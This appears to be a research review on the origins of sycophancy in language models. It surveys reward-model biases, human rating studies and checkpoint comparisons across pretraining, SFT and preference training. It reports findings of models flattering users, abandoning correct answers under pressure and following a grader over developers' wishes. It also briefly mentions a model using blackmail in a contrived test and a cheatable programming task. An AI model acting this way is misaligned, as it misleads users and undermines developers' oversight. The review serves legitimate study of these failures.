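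Following a wrong hint earns no reward, so the formula from Shapira and colleagues predicts that training will make the model less likely to follow wrong hints, if the formula is applied to each question separately. But the models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The effect was near zero for the other models.

The likely reason is that the network did not learn about each question separately. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as a random guess, so following hints helped on average, and the network also followed them on questions where doing so did not help. The accounting equation that Soubki and colleagues use still matched the measured changes to within 0.033, because it takes the actual changes in probability as input.

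This experiment rewarded every correct answer and no incorrect ones, but the model still became sycophantic because the user's suggestion was a good enough guide to the correct answer during training, just as black dots are a good enough guide to flies for a frog. An optimist therefore needs to show both that ratings are accurate and that the prompts include enough cases where the user is wrong. In the runs where the user's suggestion was right only 10% or 25% of the time, the same scoring rule did not teach the model to follow it.

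Researchers are now trying to build more realistic theories of such pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. To explain carry-over, a theory would also have to predict which new situations a network will treat as similar to those in training. The reweighting formula cannot do this, because it treats every prompt as a separate problem. Taken literally, it implies that a model's behaviour does not change on any prompt that training did not include.

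## Evidence from human ratings and reward models

The optimistic arguments depend on what raters reward. Much of the later research builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic in everyday tasks. The assistants praised a text more when users said they liked it, and Claude 1.3 admitted to non-existent mistakes on 98% of questions when users doubted its answers. Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers investigated whether the feedback could be responsible.

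### Agreement as a predictor of preference

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes the odds of an answer being preferred when the others stay the same. The regression predicted raters' choices in 71.3% of new pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

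Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer won, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers also did better, other things being equal. The regression can't show how raters choose when honesty and agreement conflict, because it assumes that agreement has the same effect whether the user is right or wrong.

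To study that conflict, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

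The 95% figure overstates the bias, because a bare correction is also less informative than a full answer. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer but still a severe test, because the researchers chose each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, to imitate what a very capable flatterer might write.

Five crowdworkers also judged each pair of answers, one correcting the misconception with an explanation and the other agreeing with it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. This is good evidence, in the optimists' favour, that people tend to reward the truth when they can recognise it, but a persuasive falsehood has a reasonable chance of being preferred when they can't.

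A reward model that usually prefers truthful answers can still pick sycophantic ones in many cases. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers about each misconception, and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best. The chosen answer was sycophantic for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A scorer that always preferred truthful answers would have chosen a sycophantic answer for only about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the model had written at least one truthful answer, but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

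### Whether agreement wins when the user is wrong

Raters might prefer answers that agree with the user simply because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked this by separating valid claims from invalid ones. They used HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, and Community Alignment, which contains the choices of annotators in five countries. An AI grader assessed each claim a user made, then rated the answers on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

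In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was smaller in the other two datasets, and in all three the most common result was a tie in agreeableness. The table gives the gap for several kinds of claim. A positive number means that the more agreeable answer was preferred more often.

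| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When a user is right, an accurate answer also agrees with the user, so raters who care only about accuracy will still favour answers that agree. In Sober's terms, this is selection for accuracy and selection of agreement. When a user's claim is invalid, an accurate answer has to disagree, and on these claims the datasets differ greatly. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed a user's mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured answers that challenged them. Raters in general don't prefer flattery,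 but some do in identifiable circumstances.

The Chatbot Arena result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. It is not a proper test of that conjecture, because the datasets also differ in their questions, their instructions to raters and the models that wrote the answers.

Even when raters prefer agreeing responses for good reasons, their ratings could teach a model to agree in general, much as mostly reliable hints did in Soubki and colleagues' experiment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on these ratings, so their audit can't show whether this happens or whether the ratings made any existing assistant sycophantic.

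### Emotional validation and unchallenged assumptions

A model can flatter users even when they have made no factual claim. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) define social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the self-image the user wants to maintain. They looked for three forms in preference data: validating the user's feelings and perspective, giving vague suggestions instead of clear guidance, and accepting the user's framing of a problem without question.

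An AI judge found the following rates in preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets, and in 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Form of social sycophancy | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

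The differences in validation and indirectness are small but statistically significant, and those in framing are not statistically significant. Yet finished models differ from people on all three. On a separate set of advice questions, 11 models accepted the user's framing 88% of the time on average, compared with 60% for human advisers.

This evidence counts against the adaptationist explanation. If raters had rewarded models for accepting a user's assumptions, preferred answers should have done so more often than rejected ones, but they did not. Models could instead have inherited the habit from an earlier stage of training, or acquired it as a by-product of training for something else. Yang and colleagues have applied the same measures to intermediate versions of several models, which can help to show when the habit appears.

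AI judges supplied the labels in all these analyses of preference data. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticised research on sycophancy for failing to measure how people perceive the answers. The judges agreed with human annotators in at least 83% of cases for *ELEPHANT* and about 92% for Bhattacharjee and colleagues. But several of the differences in the tables are smaller than the rates of disagreement, so they could be misleading if a judge tends to mistake ordinary warmth for sycophancy.

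### How users rate answers about their own conduct

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured people's reactions directly in three preregistered experiments. In the first two, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined being in a dispute in which, unknown to them, a Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that either endorsed their actions or sided with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

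Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also reported 6–9% more trust in the AI and were 13% more willing to return to it. After the live conversations, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies separately from their content. Endorsing the user made a significant difference to quality ratings, but a warm, human-like style did not. Participants evidently gave higher ratings because they liked being told that they were right, not because the tone was friendlier. Tone was harder to rule out in the tests of public reward models by Shapira and colleagues, where warmth and agreement went together.

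Participants frequently described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This is a problem for the claim that raters reward honesty, because people who sincerely try to reward it may give the highest ratings to models that agree with them.

The experiments have limits as evidence about preference training. All the participants lived in the United States. The replies either approved or disapproved, with no neutral version, so we can't tell how much people liked approval and how much they disliked criticism. Each participant judged only one kind of reply, whereas raters usually compare answers side by side and might notice flattery more easily. The live conversations had no community verdict, so some participants may have deserved the support they got.

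### Errors that raters share

Developers can reduce the effect of random mistakes by collecting more ratings, and can identify careless raters by checking how often they agree with others. Neither method works against a bias that most raters share. Suppose unbiased raters would split evenly between two answers, so that any two agree half the time. If instead they all like flattery and each has a 70% chance of choosing the more flattering answer, two raters will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so the bias makes the ratings look more reliable.

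*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this reasoning to raters' states of mind. Some data labelers spend long hours reading about violence, abuse or self-harm, often with low pay and little support. The paper suggests that raters under this strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. This preference would not depend on whether the answer agreed with the user's beliefs.

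In their model, if a fraction *f* of ratings come from people in an altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing a certain answer by δ, the overall probability rises by *f*δ. With *f* = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a comforting answer that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%, however many ratings a company collects. A reward model that fitted these ratings exactly would increase the answer's reward advantage by about 0.12. At the optimisation pressure from the earlier worked example (β = 2), this would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by about 1.27.

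Shared working conditions also make the data less informative than they seem. If raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1, the effective number of independent raters shrinks by a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9. A workforce of 1,000 then provides about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure precisely, but doesn't make it larger.

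All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on raters' states of mind, and most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers. They propose testing whether a rater's preference for validating answers increases as the rater sees more distressing material, which only companies with records of individual raters can do. They say the idea would be less plausible if ratings stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model and instructions. Until somebody runs such tests, the rater's state of mind is a possible source of error of unknown size.

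### Biases in current reward models

A user's wrong suggestion can also make a reward model misjudge an answer that it would otherwise score correctly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models on questions where each gave the correct answer its highest score. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases. One of the newer models had the lowest rate and an older one had the highest, but another strong recent model had a rate of 58%.

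The older model also agreed with the user about 60% of the time when the suggestion was correct, so its choice depended a good deal on what the user had said and hardly at all on whether it was true. The best of the newer models distinguished much better, agreeing with 96% of correct suggestions and 24% of wrong ones. This is progress, but a model that abandons a known answer that often is still an unreliable judge of honesty.

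Fein and colleagues found another bias, this one against admitting uncertainty. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without the phrase than with it. Training on such scores would favour bluffing over honestly admitting uncertainty.

The researchers reduced this bias by finding and removing a direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging. The same method failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems. Developers had earlier tried to remove a bias towards long answers by selecting the training data carefully, and several newer models now penalise length so much that they sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct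 one.

### Better raters, written principles and AI feedback

Raters who know more about a subject should be better at spotting persuasive falsehoods, since the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study did worst on the hardest misconceptions. But that study did not compare experts with non-experts. Expertise would also do little to reduce people's preference for being told they were right in a quarrel, which doesn't come from ignorance of the facts. It may matter more there that the rater is not the person receiving the advice.

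Changing the instructions given to a reward model can reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored with a request for truthful answers and an acknowledgement of that request. When they used the scores to choose among several answers, this version consistently selected less sycophantic ones than the original, but it still did much worse than the perfect scorer.

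Quan Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues for relying more on written prohibitions. Asking raters which answer is better invites them to reward agreement, because agreement often accompanies many things they value. Asking what is wrong with an answer directs their attention to definite faults, such as a false statement or a contradiction. The argument is reasonable for factual errors, but much social sycophancy contains no such error. An answer that accepts a doubtful premise and then gives sensible advice may violate none of the prohibitions.

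Cheng also credits written principles with making Claude less sycophantic than other assistants, citing Sharma and colleagues. The main results in Sharma and colleagues' paper don't support this. Claude 1.3 almost always gave in when challenged, and GPT-4 was the most robust when users suggested answers.

Written principles can also introduce the bias they are meant to avoid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI write scoring instructions for 20 desirable values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. The request never mentioned sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each value, they then trained a small Llama model on an AI judge's scores, once with instructions that emphasised the value and once with instructions that favoured its opposite.

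After 1,000 training steps, telling the AI judge to emphasise a value produced more inappropriate agreement than telling it to favour the opposite, for all 20 values tested. The average was 39.9% when the judge emphasised the value, 36.9% when it favoured the opposite, and 37.9% when its instructions were neutral. The gap grew throughout training. The researchers had searched for values likely to cause this problem, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. So AI feedback doesn't inevitably reward agreement, but sensible-sounding principles can lead it to do so without anyone intending it.

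The result of preference training can depend on the model that writes the answers as well as on the judge that compares them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a sycophantic tendency can pass from that model to the trained model even when the data look neutral. The test was whether the trained model abandoned correct answers to factual questions when a user objected. Checking each preferred answer for flattery would not catch a tendency transmitted this way.

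The most encouraging result for optimists comes from training on corrected preferences. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues built pairs of answers in which the preferred one affirmed the user only when human advisers had done so. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these pairs with DPO and tested it on held-back questions. On requests for advice, the original model had validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did. After training, it did so 12 points less often than people. The improvement extended to a different test, in which the model heard each side of a dispute separately. The original model validated both sides in 64% of disputes, and the corrected model did so in 6%.

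The same method nearly eliminated excessive indirectness on the held-out requests for advice, but it hardly changed how often the model accepted a user's framing. Better preference data can therefore correct some forms of sycophancy on new questions, but changing the ratings did little to stop the model from accepting users' framing, a habit the original ratings had not favoured.

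## Evidence from comparing models across training stages

The usual explanation of sycophancy, that models flatter because raters rewarded flattery, is itself adaptationist. It assumes dominance, which researchers can test by measuring sycophancy before and after preference training. They need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Few companies publish these, so most of the evidence comes from small open models.

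### The early dispute over base models

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes two conflicting findings that began the disagreement over which training stage produces sycophancy. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic showed models a short biography of a user with a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked a two-choice question on that subject. Large models tended to pick the answer that matched the user's view. They did so even before RLHF, which neither increased nor removed the tendency. In 2023, a pseudonymous researcher gave OpenAI's base models the questions about language research and found almost no sycophancy. The largest GPT-3 base model sided with the user about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only some of the later instruction-tuned models clearly tended to agree with users.

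Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) put the same kinds of question to Google's PaLM models in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion-parameter one, and by a further 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, a form of SFT, raised it by 26.0% in the smallest model, although no rater compares answers at that stage. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training examples did not teach models to distinguish a user's opinions from the user's instructions. If so, the extra sycophancy was a by-product of learning to follow instructions. The tuned models would agree that 1 + 1 = 956446 if the user did, though all but the smallest almost always rejected the claim otherwise.

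Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and concluded that pretraining and SFT had probably contributed. Two forms of sycophancy then increased during reinforcement learning: giving biased feedback on arguments the user liked or disliked, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Yet when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the answers repeated users' mistakes about poems less often. The effect of a reward model's scores evidently depends on the starting model and the optimisation method.

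Sharma and colleagues also point out that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, and Claude 2's did not. This is a weaker adaptationist claim, that raters allowed sycophancy to persist but did not create it. Finding sycophancy before preference training does not refute that claim.

### Three model families at every stage

Yang and colleagues made the most direct test of whether preference training causes sycophancy. They ran three benchmarks on every major checkpoint of three model families. In the first, the model answers a mathematical or medical question correctly and then faces increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with invented justifications and citations. The second uses Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, and the third is the *ELEPHANT* test of social sycophancy. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

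| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Matching the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
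| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. Across all nine, the score rose by about a quarter of a point on average.

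The 92% figure understates how much preference training sometimes mattered. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50% on the opinion test, so much of the SFT model's score is not sycophancy. Tülu 3 gained 12.7 points on this test during SFT and 7.2 during preference training. In log-odds, those gains are about 0.77 and 0.72, so the two stages contributed almost equally. Preference training had no consistent effect across families, but it did in OLMo 3, which became more sycophantic on every test and accounted for three of the four increases.

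OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose most in the last training stage, which uses reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The increase was 11.7 points, compared with 8.0 in SFT and 2.2 in preference training. Yang and colleagues do not explain this. Soubki and colleagues' experiment with hints showed that rewarding only correct answers can teach a model to follow users' suggestions, but opinion questions have no correct answer, so the same mechanism may not be responsible.

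The social test helps explain why models accept a user's framing much more often than human advisers do, even though raters showed no preference for this. Base models already accepted the framing at a high rate, and later training changed the rate relatively little, as we would expect of an inherited trait. Emotional validation and indirectness, which raters slightly favoured, rose sharply during SFT, before preference training could reward them.

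Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. In each model, they identified a direction in the network's activity that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing. Strengthening this direction in SmolLM3 raised an AI judge's sycophancy rating from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100, but the rating hardly rose in OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each set of training examples activated the direction. In two of the three families, SFT and preference examples activated it about equally on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. In every family, the four datasets that activated the direction most strongly came from SFT.

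This doesn't rule out an effect from the preference data. In all three families, the preferred answers activated the direction more strongly than the rejected ones, as an adaptationist would predict. The number of examples is also a poor measure of influence, because SFT trains a model to imitate each example, while DPO trains it on the difference between two answers. The direction may also partly track a warm, personal style, since the highest-scoring examples tend to contain named people and words such as "glad" and "fun".

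### Following a suggestion and giving way to an objection

An answer changes only if the user's influence is stronger than the model's commitment to the answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* separates these two quantities in 13 checkpoints from five lineages, a lineage being a base model and the models trained from it. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probability of each option directly. They define

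gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 10%. The gap in log probability is ln 8, or about 2.1, so a suggestion that reduces the gap by 1.5 won't change the answer. If the probabilities were 50% and 20%, the gap would be only about 0.9, and the same reduction would change the answer.

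Training after the base stage made models' leading answers two to twenty times firmer on this logarithmic scale. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than base models, even though they gave the suggestions no less weight. Weaker firmness might also explain why the base models tested by Yang and colleagues abandoned correct answers so often, although that study did not measure firmness.

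Every base model already gave more weight to some sources than to others. For example, a professor's claim influenced it more than a claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". In ten such comparisons across four datasets, base and released models gave more weight to the same source in 196 of 200 cases. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to come from pretraining, though some later training recipes increased it several-fold.

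The results were different in conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three testable base models mostly kept their correct answers, but most released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly. The tendency to back down had appeared by the end of SFT. In Tülu 3 it peaked there and preference training reduced it, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

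*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* covers far more models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them saved during pretraining. In the main test, the model reads someone's account of what they did, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers supply the model's first verdict, which calls the action either wrong or acceptable. The user then objects, states an opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Models often abandon the supplied verdict even without pressure, so the researchers subtract the changes that follow the neutral remark.

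Models in most lineages already tended to change their verdicts under pressure before SFT, but this tendency appeared at different times. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the probability of changing the verdict by 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage. This effect grew to 0.59 after only 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late phase of pretraining in which the developers had added examples of instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B showed the effect from its first available checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, the effect was small until SFT, when it rose from 0.10 to 0.27. The effect typically changed by about 0.11 between the base model and the released one, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

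These results agree with Yang and colleagues' finding that much of a model's sycophancy appears before preference training, which has no consistent effect on average sycophancy. The two papers disagree about objections that give neither a reason nor another answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that base models mostly resist these bare objections, while *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that most lineages already give way to them before SFT. Yang and colleagues' test can't settle this because many of its rebuttals contain more than a bare objection.

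The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the studies tested different kinds of answers. In the first, a model had to abandon its own correct answer. In the second, it had to abandon a verdict that someone else had written for it and that it might never have given, which is presumably easier. The larger study also counts changes in probability too small to change the answer. Developers also use "base model" differently, since some add instructions during mid-training and others wait until SFT. Still, neither study suggests that models first learn to give way during preference training.

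### Which questions a model gives way on

Models that give way equally often on average can do so on different questions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, the researchers tried to use earlier checkpoints to predict each released model's pattern of giving way across 240 moral accounts, after allowing for verdicts that change without pressure. Predictions from the base model typically removed only 3% of the remaining error. Those from SFT checkpoints removed between 39% and 89% in the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 lineages. Those from DPO checkpoints mostly removed between 78% and 97% across the lineages with a DPO stage that the researchers followed in detail.

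Hermes 3 and Meta's own model, which different developers trained from the same Llama 3.1 base, responded quite differently to the story about peanuts. An opposing opinion made Hermes 3 far more likely to change its verdict (94%, up from 12%), but made Meta's model only somewhat more likely to do so (60%, up from 49%). Someone auditing a model for sycophancy would therefore learn little about its weak points from its base model or from another model trained from the same base.

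On this finer scale, SFT and preference training matter much more than the averages suggest. But the resulting pattern could be a by-product of training for something else, or an accident of the data, so the result doesn't show that raters favoured it. A checkpoint near the end of training will resemble the finished model simply because little training remains, so only the improvement over the SFT checkpoint is evidence of what preference training did.

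### When preference training adds to sycophancy

OLMo 3 is the clearest case of preference training making a model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* describes a test in which the model faced objections to its correct answers on 1,000 factual questions. The 11 objections ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research proved the answer wrong. The model abandoned its answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 percentage points from SFT to DPO, but they used stronger rebuttals, and the SFT model already gave way to those 60.5% of the time.

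Most of the increase came from pairs of answers that nobody had judged. OLMo 3's developers built about half of the preference data by labeling answers from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and answers from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way to an objection. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave way 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

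Yet an AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time. In Sober's terms, the labels led to selection for answers from the larger model, but only selection of its tendency to give way. Preference training had a strong effect here, so dominance largely holds, but the effect did not come from raters rewarding agreement.

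The effect also depends on how the pairs are built. Tülu 3's developers had a GPT model judge answers from a varied pool of models, and Tülu 3 gave way slightly less often on the same test after DPO than before. When the researchers instead trained it on pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate at which it gave way more than doubled.

These findings are compatible with the theory that preference training amplifies sycophancy, because Shapira and colleagues predict an increase only where the rewards favour agreement. Their reward models favoured agreement on a minority of prompts, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a modest preference for agreement in human ratings. Increases on some prompts and decreases on others could easily cancel out.

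The starting rate also matters, because substantial selection may raise an already high score only slightly. Adding 1 to the log-odds, as in the earlier worked example, would raise SmolLM3's score on the opinion test from 91.8% to only 96.8%. But its score did not rise at all, which suggests that preference training put no net pressure on this form of sycophancy. OLMo 3 started giving way to objections after training on answers that never show anyone doing so, which is a different problem for the theory because the reweighting formula cannot predict it.

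### Values, personas and safe behaviour

If sycophancy is mostly in place before preference training, helpfulness and honesty may be too, as optimists who rely on pretraining would expect. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They found that directions in OLMo 3's activity corresponding to traits such as evil and sycophancy form within the first 0.22% of pretraining and can still be used to steer the finished model. This shows that the model inherits representations of these traits from pretraining, but a model can represent a trait without displaying it often, so it doesn't show that the model's character is inherited too.

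In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models express on 11 contested subjects, using questions such as whether a country should stop immigration. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had a large and rapid effect. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, its answers became more supportive of immigration instead.

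Preference training on two standard datasets then changed these positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which is a little too strong, since one method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the generally small effects to the data, in which preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style and seldom in the values they express.

To check this, they built pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 0.53. PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, still changed almost nothing, probably because it penalizes moving away from the SFT model. Preference training can therefore reshape a model's values, but whether it does depends on the algorithm and on how much the answers in each pair differ.

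The best evidence from large commercial models comes from Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. It compares versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that received only SFT after pretraining with the released models, which also went through every later training stage. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task on which the model could cheat. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn that it may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

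None of these tests isolates honesty. The closest is Yang and colleagues' test of whether a model keeps a correct answer under pressure. Preference training improved SmolLM3's result by 5.4 points and Tülu 3's by 5.8, and worsened OLMo 3's by 3.3. The two improvements are some evidence for the optimistic case, but both models still abandoned more than 40% of their correct answers.

### Selection inherited from other models

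A trait that appears during SFT may still come partly from raters' preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote a sizable portion of the SFT answers in their three model families. Raters might have favoured agreement in one model, and the next model might then have learned it from that model's answers. Similarly, in biology, a trait that a species inherited may be an adaptation that selection favoured in its ancestors. Bhatia and colleagues' model learned its neutral answers from GPT-3.5, where raters could likewise have favoured them.

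Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* shows that SFT can transmit behaviour in this way. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to the same 10,000 prompts, varying which model wrote the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model expressed doubt that the year was 2026 and used blackmail in a contrived test. With answers from the models that OLMo 3's developers had used, it largely did neither. A third trait, expressing distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, depended much less on which model wrote the answers.

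When the researchers dropped every prompt for which an answer mentioned a date, the model remained just as confused about the year. When they kept those prompts but replaced Gemini's answers with the other models' answers, the confusion disappeared. Developers who filter flattery out of their SFT data may therefore still pass on the habits of the model that wrote the data.

Models can be sycophantic before their own preference training, and learning from the answers of preference-trained chatbots probably doesn't explain all of this. Instruction tuning made Wei and colleagues' PaLM models more sycophantic, even though Google built the instruction data mostly from existing collections of language tasks, not from chatbots' answers. To measure how much sycophancy comes from chatbots' answers, researchers could train one base model on answers written only by people and another on answers from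 a preference-trained chatbot, then compare their sycophancy before giving either any preference training.

The measurements have other weaknesses. Yang and colleagues tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and relied on AI judges, even for incoherent text from base models. The two larger comparisons of checkpoints include some models of around 70 billion parameters and mostly use the models' probabilities instead of judges, but they mainly measure single-letter or single-word answers. A model may behave differently when it reasons at length before answering.

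In the models that researchers have traced, pretraining and SFT explain most good conduct better than the model's own preference training does. This weakens the claim that a model behaves well because raters rewarded it for doing so. The claim could still be true of the earlier model that wrote the SFT answers, but adaptationists who argue this need evidence about how raters shaped that model.

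## Evidence from training experiments and deployed models

Comparing checkpoints can show when a trait appeared, but not how the model would behave if the scoring were different. Researchers can test that by changing the scoring or what the model is told about it. Companies also change the scoring when they update a chatbot, and one such update made ChatGPT flatter its users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

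### Teaching models what their grader wants

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work. As long as the grader rewards what developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows its developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by training models on invented documents. In these documents, the grader rewarded one behavior while users or developers wanted another. The researchers then observed which behavior the models chose.

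Most of their tests used harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model learned that OpenAI's grader preferred double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. A language model had written about 4,600 documents for each side of the conflict, including news articles, style guides and transcripts of staff meetings. The documents described what the grader and the leadership preferred, but not how AI models responded, because the model being tested might have imitated those responses.

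The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated

gap = log-odds(double quotes, if the grader prefers them) − log-odds(double quotes, if the leadership prefers them)

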